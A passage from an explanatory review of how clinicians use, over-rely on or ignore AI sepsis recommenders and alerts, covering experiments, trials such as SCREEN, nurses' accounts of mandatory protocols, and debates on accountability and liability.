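If these physicians had simply ignored the recommendation, they would have stayed at about 47%. To see how they reached 56%, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid of fluid against vasopressors and checked whether each physician chose the recommended treatment, an adjacent one or one further away. An adjacent treatment matches the advice on either fluid or vasopressors and differs by one step on the other. For example, if the software recommends no fluid and no vasopressor, giving no fluid but starting one vasopressor is adjacent.

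| Choice | Without advice | With a single recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended treatment | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent treatment, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent treatment, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The first row shows over-reliance. Physicians chose the recommended treatment more than three times as often when they could see the recommendation, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Some of them therefore adopted worse plans than they would probably have chosen alone.

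The other two rows show physicians correcting the advice. They made fewer small changes when the advice was good and seem to have made more when it was poor. When it was poor, those who chose a treatment adjacent to the recommended one were far more likely to make an optimal decision than those who chose something further away. Taken alone, the rise in the last row could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two rows is unlikely to be.

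Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, which means changing a plan in response to advice without following the advice exactly. The physicians most often kept the software's suggestion on fluid and altered the one on vasopressors. They also chose conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond. The software could not have recommended these plans, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional.

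A physician may plan to give a litre of fluid, see a recommendation for a vasopressor and no fluid, and settle on half a litre with a vasopressor on standby. That physician has neither accepted nor rejected the advice. If the original plan and the advice are both wrong, choosing between them cannot produce the right treatment, but reconsidering the patient can.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues with 25 doctors in specialist training, doctors rarely accepted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment unless the advice had first led them to a new one. One patient had excess fluid and worsening breathing. Of the 19 doctors who saw AI output mentioning diuretics, 12 considered giving them and 9 of those prescribed them. Of the 6 who saw no AI output, 1 considered diuretics. For another patient, the software indicated that stopping all treatment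 would work best. One doctor was puzzled, then realised that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure, and planned to give some fluid and see whether the patient improved.

In the later experiment, seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One said it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." If the advice worked because physicians felt watched, the benefit might fade as they got used to the software.

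The evidence for adaptation is promising but thin. It rests on six cases, and the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data, to explain a result they already had. Moving one step away from bad advice helped because good treatments often lay one step away in these cases. If a recommender were wrong by three steps, a physician who moved one step away could still harm the patient. Adaptation was less evident in the other advice formats. When the software listed poor treatments to consider, the share of physicians who chose one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When the advice was to avoid a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

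### Why doctors catch blatant errors more readily

Doctors in the simulated ward stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations, while physicians in the written cases adopted good and poor recommendations at similar rates. The two studies addressed different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Neither varied the size of the error in steps, which would be the proper test of whether error size explains the difference. Still, the difference makes sense given how doctors judge a dose.

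Experienced doctors have a rough range of acceptable doses in mind, and the eye-tracking showed that advice outside this range attracts their attention at once. Advice within it resembles a reasonable colleague's opinion, and in sepsis the range is wide. Without any advice, the 228 physicians between them chose an average of nearly eight different treatments for each case. A wrong recommendation will often match what some competent doctor would have done, so a doctor who sees that it differs from their own plan has little evidence that it is wrong.

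Plausible errors may also do more harm in total. A tenfold overdose is dangerous, but somebody will probably stop it. An extra 40 mL of fluid an hour looks harmless each time a doctor approves it, but adds up to almost a litre in a day. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme doses to find a lower limit on how often doctors follow dangerous advice, and they warn that borderline recommendations might produce different results.

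The purpose of a treatment recommender is to find doses that doctors would not have chosen, and some of these might save lives. But at the bedside, a valuable discovery and a serious malfunction can look the same. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A doctor who approves only familiar doses will avoid the software's worst errors but gain little from using it.

### Conditions the experiments did not reproduce

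Participants in these studies were not in the middle of a night shift and had one patient at a time. Doctors in the simulated ward had no time limit and took about five minutes per patient. The 228 physicians typically finished the study in 18 minutes. On a real unit, a doctor may see a recommendation while another patient is deteriorating and a relative is waiting to talk. None of these studies measured how much fatigue and divided attention affect a doctor's ability to notice an error.

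Doctors also faced no consequences for refusing the advice. They didn't have to justify the decision in writing, explain it to a manager, or worry about how it would look if the patient died. The only social pressure in any of the studies came from the nurse's three scripted prompts, and even those changed two doctors' minds.

Each participant saw the software's advice for only a handful of patients, too few to form habits, and knew that researchers were studying how they used it. In the simulated ward, a third of the recommendations were dangerous, which would make most people wary. A doctor who has approved several hundred sensible doses over six months may look less closely at the next one. She may also have stopped working out her own dose first, leaving her nothing to compare the software's dose with.

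The experiments also left out some of the ways doctors can catch and correct mistakes in practice. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 think-aloud study said they would have gathered more information at the bedside. They might, for instance, have raised the patient's legs to see whether the extra blood returning to the heart improved the circulation, or scanned the heart with ultrasound. Doctors can also give a small amount of fluid and check its effect an hour later. The experiments allowed only one decision per patient, so participants couldn't discover a mistake and reverse it.

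The experiments may also have tested the wrong people. Intensive care doctors usually set a target blood pressure and leave the nurse to adjust the vasopressor within a reasonable range. If a hospital installed a recommender that showed a new dose every hour, bedside nurses could be the most exposed to its errors. None of these studies measured how nurses respond.

Studies in working intensive care units could fill some of these gaps. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician on British patients' data, at first without showing the results to the doctors on duty, and to display them later. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next study, in which bedside computers run the system in real time in four units.

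## Are sepsis alerts on hospital wards ignored, obeyed or made into orders?

Treatment recommenders have hardly been used outside research, but sepsis alerts have run on hospital wards for years, and electronic records log how staff respond to them. Doctors and nurses reject or ignore many alerts, including a good share of the correct ones. But some hospitals have attached rules to their alerts that may require a nurse to act on a warning she doesn't believe.

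### How doctors answered TREWS alerts

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins alert, appears as a notice in the corner of the patient's record, and doctors can carry on working without responding to it. Suchi Saria, who led the research and founded a company to develop the software, said in Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, "This is not a tool to tell them what to do."

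Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed the alert at five hospitals for two years. It flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, including 82% of those that met the researchers' criteria for sepsis in a later search of the records. Doctors and other senior clinicians entered a judgement on 89% of the alerts, usually within three hours. This is higher than the 6–45% response rates that Henry and colleagues cite for other systems.

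The clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. The table compares their answers with the later search of the records. The bottom row is approximate because it comes from published percentages.

| | Met the criteria for sepsis | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Clinician did not confirm it | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts on patients with sepsis and about 25% of the alerts on patients without it. They could partly tell correct alerts from false ones, and were clearly not obeying the software.

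The 2,200 or so unconfirmed alerts on patients with sepsis may overstate under-reliance, because some of those patients may not have developed sepsis until the day after the doctor dismissed the alert. The 5,256 confirmed alerts on patients without sepsis may overstate over-reliance, because a doctor who treats an infection early may prevent the organ damage that the sepsis criteria require.

Henry and colleagues also looked at a narrower group, in which dismissing an alert is harder to defend. These patients had sepsis, a clinician answered their alert within three hours, and they went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics, usually four days or more. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these 2,463 alerts (29%).

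Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert in the evening or at night, or when the patient was younger or lacked the typical symptoms. Henry and colleagues suggest that on a busy shift, dismissing an alert may seem quicker than completing the documentation. A warning could be most useful for patients without typical symptoms, because doctors are least likely to suspect sepsis in them unprompted.

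Emergency department staff responded most readily. Henry and colleagues give several possible reasons, including the department's emphasis on SEP-1, the federal quality measure. If that is right, some clinicians answered the alert promptly because of the measure, whatever they thought of the software.

### Why prompt confirmation proves little about the alert

Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or left it unanswered. A companion study examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, and Scientific American reported the result as an 18% cut in hospital mortality.

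However, every patient in that analysis had an alert. The 18% is the difference between patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert promptly and patients whose clinicians didn't.

Suppose TREWS flags two patients. One has a high fever, shivering and cloudy urine, and the doctor confirms sepsis within ten minutes. The other has liver failure and a bleeding ulcer, which could explain the low blood pressure, and the doctor dismisses the alert. The first patient would probably have had prompt antibiotics without any software, and had a better chance of survival from the start. Researchers can adjust for age and abnormal blood tests, but much less easily for how obvious the sepsis looked or how good the doctor was. To isolate the effect of the alert, they would need to compare these patients with similar ones whose alerts were hidden from staff.

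The same difficulty affects a 2026 trial of a different alert, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*. Staff could choose whether to act on the alert, and they reassessed or treated 48.4% of the 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours. About 1.1% of the patients who received a response had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.1% of those who did not. The difference could mean that the alert was useful, or that staff were already attentive to the patients they could help.

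### COMPOSER and the cases it leaves alone

A before-and-after study avoids that problem because it counts all patients with sepsis, regardless of how staff responded. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego that introduced COMPOSER in December 2022. The alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month. For more than half of the alerts, nurses replied that they would notify a doctor immediately. They closed only 5.9% without responding.

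In the five months after the alert was launched, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for season, patient mix and earlier trends predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert. The difference of 1.9 percentage points means about 22 fewer deaths than predicted.

But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The remaining 1.1 points depend on the model's forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison hospital without the alert over the same months. Boussina and colleagues also didn't study flagged patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so the result doesn't include any harm from unnecessary antibiotics.

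COMPOSER raises few alerts partly because it doesn't score every patient. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER withholds a score from unfamiliar cases, including those that look unfamiliar only because values are missing or wrong. According to Boussina and colleagues, this reduces false alarms by 75%.

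This lets the clinician judge an unusual patient without seeing a poorly founded score. It works only if staff don't take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The system's developers have since added a second check, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. When the risk score falls in an uncertain range, a language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as a flare of heart failure.

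### The randomised evidence

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial on the wards of five Saudi hospitals, published in 2024 as *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. Its alert used a fixed rule, without machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert went to both the nurse and the doctor, and the hospitals had trained them to respond to it.

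The software ran on every ward from the start, but at first nobody could see its alerts. The researchers then made the alerts visible on one group of wards after another, in random order. Critical Care Reviews reports the unadjusted results.

| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 29,442 | 30,613 |
| Patients who triggered an alert | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| Of those, had a lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
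| Of those, had intravenous fluid within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Newly needed a machine to replace kidney function | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Had an emergency call, usually for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Caught *C. difficile*, a bowel infection linked to antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Visible alerts doubled the use of fluid, but doctors mostly did not obey them. They acknowledged the alert for 72% of flagged patients, yet only one flagged patient in seven received fluid within 12 hours.

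Almost the same share of patients died in both groups, but after adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers reported a 15% lower risk of death with visible alerts (margin of error 7% to 23%). Some adjustment was necessary because the alerts became visible during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had Covid on admission, against 5.2% in the other. If the patients with visible alerts were sicker but died at about the same rate, the alerts may have helped them.

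In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician considers the benefit minuscule and interprets the extra kidney treatment, emergency calls and bowel infections as signs of overtreatment. He also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

Both the benefit and the harm look too large for the alerts alone to explain. Critical Care Reviews gives one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, which comes to about 140 deaths. But within 12 hours of the alert, only about 330 more patients had fluid, and about 170 more had a lactate test, than the rates on the other wards would predict. Earlier antibiotics and closer watching may also have saved lives, though it would take a lot of both. About 250 more patients than expected needed kidney treatment, and 330 extra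 infusions can't plausibly account for that many. Covid can injure the kidneys, and the groups probably still differed in ways that the adjustment didn't capture.

Earlier trials don't settle whether alerts reduce deaths. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised studies of 3,409 patients with sepsis. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the margin of error ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four studies that measured the time to antibiotics, patients received them an average of five minutes sooner with alerts. A modest benefit is quite possible, but nobody has shown that machine learning makes it larger.

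### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many, especially false ones. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that false alarms from many systems are so frequent that staff turn the alerts off without acknowledging them. Even with TREWS, clinicians were less likely to answer an alert if there had been many others in the previous 24 hours.

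The problem can worsen suddenly. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the Epic Sepsis Model produced 43% more alerts a day in the first months of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled. Nurses at the University of Michigan found the volume unmanageable, and the hospital paused the alerts. The study did not measure alert fatigue directly.

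Ignoring alerts can be sensible for a nurse with too little time. In the first Michigan study, about one alert in eight was correct. At that rate, a nurse who spends ten minutes on each alert spends 80 minutes for every patient with sepsis she finds, and her other patients need that time too. But correct alerts look the same as false ones, so a nurse who ignores alerts will also ignore correct ones.

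On wards, under-reliance on alerts is at least as well documented as over-reliance. Henry and colleagues counted hundreds of dismissed alerts for patients who later needed days of antibiotics, and staff using other systems left most alerts unanswered. There is no comparable count of doctors who gave harmful treatment because they believed an alert, and the evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, says he has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

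Part of this imbalance comes from what hospitals record. When a doctor dismisses an alert, the log records it, and a later diagnosis can prove the dismissal wrong. Over-reliance is harder to prove because the log doesn't show what the doctor would have done without the alert. It may therefore be more common than the records suggest, though it would have to be very common to match the number of ignored alerts.

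Some hospitals respond to ignored alerts by requiring staff to respond to them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems rigorously. The policy Mitchell describes lets nurses draw their own conclusions about each alert, but other nurses describe rules that were stricter.

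### Adam Hart and the dialysis patient

According to Scientific American, Adam Hart had been a nurse for years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when he was sent to help in the emergency department. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and while Hart was listening to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluid, as the protocol required.

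Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

The article doesn't give her weight or the volume in the protocol, but the standard sepsis dose of 30 mL/kg shows why Hart objected. A 70 kg patient would receive 2,100 mL. Healthy kidneys would remove the excess as urine over the next day or so. If the kidneys have failed, nearly all of it stays in the body until the next dialysis, which may be two days away. Only about a quarter of a salt solution, here roughly 500 mL, remains in the blood vessels for long. The other 1,600 mL seeps into the tissues, and some of it can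 collect in the lungs. A dialysis session often removes two or three litres, so removing this infusion could take most of a session.

The alert may well have been right that the woman had sepsis, since her blood pressure was dangerously low and a dialysis catheter is a common route for bacteria into the blood. Some patients with both sepsis and kidney failure do need fluid. The danger came from the rule that required an infusion after the alert, before anyone had considered her kidneys, so a more accurate alert would not have removed that danger.

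A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of care teams. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page lists the case as Incident 1374, based on one report. The story is Hart's account, without the charge nurse's version, and nobody can know what effect the fluid would have had.

### Melissa Beebe and the leukaemia patient

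The Wall Street Journal reported the second case in June 2023, and Becker's Hospital Review summarises it. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. Leukaemia alone can cause an abnormal white cell count, which many sepsis alerts treat as a warning sign.

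Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the software flagged a patient. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she believed she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, although this added to his costs and risked infection. The test was negative. She told the newspaper that she felt "moral distress" when she knew what was right for a patient but could not act on it.

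UC Davis disputed her account of the rules. It said that steps such as drawing blood after an alert are recommended, not required, and that a nurse who disagrees should use her judgement and contact the physician. It also said that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

This is also one nurse's account, and Beebe was a union representative who had questioned other monitoring technology at the hospital. The negative test doesn't prove she was right, because blood cultures miss most cases of sepsis. Infection can also kill a leukaemia patient quickly, so many doctors would want a blood test even if they thought sepsis unlikely. But the case shows that a nurse can follow an alert without relying on it, since Beebe drew the blood even though she was convinced the software was wrong.

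Her version and the hospital's may both be accurate. A protocol can be optional on paper but harder to depart from than to follow. A nurse can follow it without explaining herself, but if she wants to depart from it, she has to interrupt a doctor, explain why and accept the blame if the patient deteriorates.

### How rules can decide without anyone trusting the software

A nurse in Beebe's position might think an alert has only a 2% chance of being right. Drawing blood takes ten minutes and nobody will criticise her for it. Refusing means finding a doctor every time and, in one case out of 50, perhaps facing a disciplinary hearing. She will probably draw blood every time. An auditor would then see 100% agreement with the software and might wrongly diagnose automation bias. She already believes what a course on the limits of AI would teach her, so her behaviour would change only if the hospital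 changed the rule or the penalty.

Under the protocol, a committee decides in advance what should happen to every patient with an alert, so the decision is no longer made at the bedside. Committees did this long before machine learning. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a 2026 review, covers 17 studies in which people, mostly nurses, screened patients by hand, using paper forms in eight of them. Eight of the 17 studies introduced the screening together with a new sepsis protocol. In two, nurses could start tests themselves after a positive result, and in two, a positive result brought a rapid response team of critical care staff to the ward. A rule on a paper form can replace a nurse's decision as effectively as an algorithm can, although software can apply the rule to every patient all day.

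Quality measures push protocols towards more treatment. SEP-1 scores only patients with sepsis, so a hospital loses credit when one of them gets fluid late, but not when a patient without sepsis gets two litres unnecessarily. In the COMPOSER study, 59.3% of eligible patients got the full 30 mL/kg on time, against an expected 53.9%. Boussina and colleagues list this as an improvement in care. It may have been one for most of these patients, but the measure can't identify any who didn't benefit.

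Rules address a real problem, because clinicians left roughly 2,200 TREWS alerts unconfirmed in patients who met the criteria for sepsis. If the hospitals had required treatment after every alert, those patients would have been treated promptly, but so would about 15,400 patients who did not meet the criteria, or seven for each patient with sepsis. Including that many patients without sepsis might be reasonable if the rule required only a blood test, but not if it required two litres of fluid.

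National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses to try to measure how often nurses feel overruled. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Those roughly 250 nurses described their freedom to refuse as follows.

| Could the nurse override the system? | Share of the 24% | Approximate number |
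|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 43 |
| Only with permission from a doctor or supervisor | 34% | 85 |
| No | 31% | 78 |

About 16% of all the nurses surveyed had therefore received a prompt that they thought was wrong and could not override on their own authority. The survey is weak evidence about sepsis. It covered every kind of AI and included staffing decisions as well as patient care, and nobody checked whether the nurses or the systems were right. The union also has a stake in the answer, and nurses with a grievance may have been more willing to respond. Still, the survey suggests that Beebe's experience was not unique.

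### Calling the rapid response team automatically

The RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey chose to have software alert the rapid response team directly, so ward staff don't have to decide whether a patient's risk score justifies a call. The software, the Epic Deterioration Index, estimates a patient's risk of serious decline from any cause, including sepsis, and updates its score every 15 minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a score of 60 or more counts as a red alert, which goes to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor.

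In 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, which Rutgers Health summarises in *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. After the system was introduced, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

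The automatic calls probably don't account for the whole reduction in deaths. An 18% reduction in the odds of death corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while the number of patients who had an activation rose by about 12 per 100. If the extra activations alone had prevented those deaths, they would have saved more than one in four of the additional patients, which is hard to believe. Some patients whom the team would have seen anyway may have benefited from an earlier visit. Nahass and colleagues credit staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls together. Because they compared periods before and after the change, other improvements in care could also have contributed.

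Even so, the study is the best argument here for open delegation. The only decision left to the software is whether to tell someone with critical care training about the patient. The team still decides whether to give fluid, antibiotics or nothing, and can examine the patient first. A false alarm takes up some of the team's time, whereas in Hart's case the protocol called for an infusion that would have been hard to undo.

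Who receives the message also matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study in which an emergency department combined a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Assigning the task to a named person who could speed up the antibiotics may have mattered more than the flag.

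Too many automatic calls can also cause fatigue. At Duke University Hospital, a similar system notifies the response team's charge nurse 8.7 times a day, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. A dedicated team can probably manage that many, but a ward nurse with several patients and a sepsis protocol to follow might not be able to.

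## Who is accountable when a clinician follows the system and the patient is harmed?

The record names the clinician who signed a harmful order, whatever the software or protocol contributed to it. That clinician may face blame, a complaint to a regulator and a lawsuit, each with its own standard. Moral responsibility concerns whether the clinician deserves blame, and legal liability concerns who must compensate the patient. Professional duty concerns whether the clinician met the profession's standards, and a regulator can end the career of one who did not. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that moral accountability can exist without legal liability, and legal liability without moral accountability. A doctor who carelessly signs for a dangerous dose deserves blame even if a nurse stops the infusion before it does any harm. A hospital may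 have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

Regulators have begun to receive complaints about clinicians' use of AI. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, received eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to the trade magazine HSJ. It investigated two of the 2025 complaints and closed the rest at the initial check. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one more in 2026.

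### Control and understanding

Many philosophers hold people responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood well enough what they were doing and the likely consequences. Losing control through recklessness or being ignorant through negligence is no excuse. Habli and colleagues use the example of the AI Clinician to argue that a treatment recommender weakens both control and understanding.

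A doctor who uses the system has no control over how it turns 48 items from the patient's record into a dose, and can't find out exactly why it recommended that dose. The software uses only the patient's current state, so it may recommend an abrupt change in vasopressor dose that most doctors would avoid. It may recommend more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor might disregard a bizarre blood result as a probable laboratory mistake, but the software treats it as accurate. A doctor who follows the system has therefore left it to interpret the data, which is an important part of treating sepsis.

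Habli and colleagues accept that the doctor still meets both conditions for accountability when she makes the final choice to follow the advice or not. But they think she faces a dilemma. If she works out the treatment herself, the software adds little. If she accepts its advice blindly, she gives up the control and understanding that would justify holding her responsible. Developers and safety engineers are not in a much better position, because developers can't specify every situation in intensive care in advance and safety engineers can't measure the risk in all of them. Habli and colleagues conclude that no one involved robustly meets the traditional conditions. They want to extend moral accountability to developers and safety engineers, and they think the concept itself needs revising.

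Clinicians deciding whether to follow or ignore a system's advice can also adjust it. Many of the 228 physicians who treated written sepsis cases with a recommender's help adjusted its advice to suit the patient. The dilemma is most serious when the advice is plausible but wrong.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

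*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to malpractice law. All three people who wrote the 2020 paper also worked on this one, so the two papers represent one school of thought. A liability sink absorbs legal liability for the others involved, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. In its guidance, NHS England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. Yet that person usually had no say in how the developers built the software or whether the hospital bought it.

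They compare the clinician to the driver of a self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot handed back control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything, but a British court would probably still hold the driver liable. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed "a potential liability sink" among his declared interests.

Doctors employed by the NHS seldom pay damages themselves. NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that the public indemnity schemes cover negligence claims over care that involves AI, even if staff used the software outside approved processes. But when a hospital pays for an employee's negligence, the case still depends on a finding that the employee was at fault. Lawton and colleagues add that a serious error can lead to depression, post-traumatic stress and even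 suicide among the clinicians involved. Learning from the error sometimes helps them recover, but learning is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made it.

### Does a lack of control excuse the clinician?

"Lack of control" can mean lack of control over the system's recommendation or over the doctor's order. A doctor can't control the dose the system recommends, but she can control the dose she orders, which is the one the patient receives.

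In the example of the waterlogged patient, the software is wrong because it lacks a fact the doctor has in front of her. If she orders the fluid anyway, being unable to see inside the software does not excuse her, because she could have known the dose was wrong and changed it.

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 500 mL of fluid, gives 750 mL on the software's advice, and harms the patient because of a hidden fault in the software. She doesn't deserve blame, because she reasonably didn't know about the fault, and many competent doctors would have given 750 mL without any software. Reasonable ignorance has always excused doctors, and it excuses her even though she had full control of the order throughout.

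Lack of control matters more when it affects the order itself. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that introduces decision support, perhaps for early sepsis detection, after it has outperformed humans in research. The clinic turns its doctors into "controllers" who review the output, then gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. Soon they approve whatever the system recommends. Most of the blame for a bad order then belongs to the people who designed the job. Some may remain with a doctor who knew she had stopped checking and told nobody, though a junior doctor might have good reason to fear complaining. A nurse who needs permission to refuse a protocol, as Melissa Beebe said she did, has even less control.

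Lack of control frees a clinician from blame only if she couldn't realistically have ordered anything else. A real decision requires conditions such as time and authority, and Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists similar ones. These conditions therefore also help to assign blame. After a harmful order, an investigator could check which ones the clinician lacked and who was responsible for providing them.

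Blaming one party more also doesn't require blaming another less. A hospital may be badly at fault for its staffing without making a careless doctor any less careless. Elish's idea is that operators get more blame than they deserve, but they may still deserve some. Even a blameless doctor owes the patient an account of what happened. Habli and colleagues think a patient could reasonably want to know why the doctor followed a recommendation she neither controlled nor understood.

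### The clinician as failsafe

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ in May, criticises the whole arrangement. It describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A specialist who overrides it must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and is liable for a late diagnosis if the software was right.

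American, European and World Health Organization authorities all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, this moves responsibility for the software's safety from developers to doctors. It also assumes that clinicians with no time or attention to spare can reliably catch a complex system's mistakes while caring for patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in the Lancet, calling such oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

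The experiments on clinicians largely support the factual part of this argument. Doctors stop most extreme doses but are much worse at spotting plausible errors, so a manufacturer shouldn't rely on them as a failsafe. An individual doctor may still be at fault for a particular order if they missed something obvious, even if doctors in general are unreliable checkers.

The usual reply is that doctors are already accountable for acting on tests and advice they can't fully check. NHS Resolution tells clinicians to check AI results "as with any other test or result". *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) likens negligent use of a flawed recommendation to misreading a diagnostic test. Lawton and colleagues themselves mention machines that interpret heart tracings by methods the doctor can't easily inspect.

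Giorgetti and colleagues think decision support is not comparable to an X-ray or a senior colleague's advice. An X-ray records the patient's condition, and the doctor has to interpret it. Decision support combines the patient's data with medical knowledge to produce a recommendation that the doctor could follow without further thought. A doctor could also follow a senior colleague's advice that way, but the doctor can ask the colleague for reasons, and the colleague is also accountable for the advice.

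Comparing sepsis alerts with laboratory tests helps show who is accountable, though it doesn't support everything that advocates of the comparison want. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two samples and reports a lactate of 4.3 for a patient whose real level is 1.2. If the result fitted how the patient looked, few people would blame the doctor for giving fluid because of it. The laboratory is accountable for the mix-up, and the doctor is accountable for reading the result correctly and noticing if it is absurd. On the same principle, a doctor who receives a sepsis alert would be accountable for knowing that most alerts are false and for examining the patient. The hospital or the system's maker would be accountable for a score based on the wrong patient's data.

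The principle is harder to apply to a recommended dose. A laboratory can test its equipment on a sample of known concentration, but no one knows the correct volume of fluid for any patient.

### The legal standard of care

In England, a patient who sues for negligence must prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this probably caused the harm. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two cases that set the standard. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctors used neither muscle relaxants nor restraint. He lost the case because a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice the doctor followed. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

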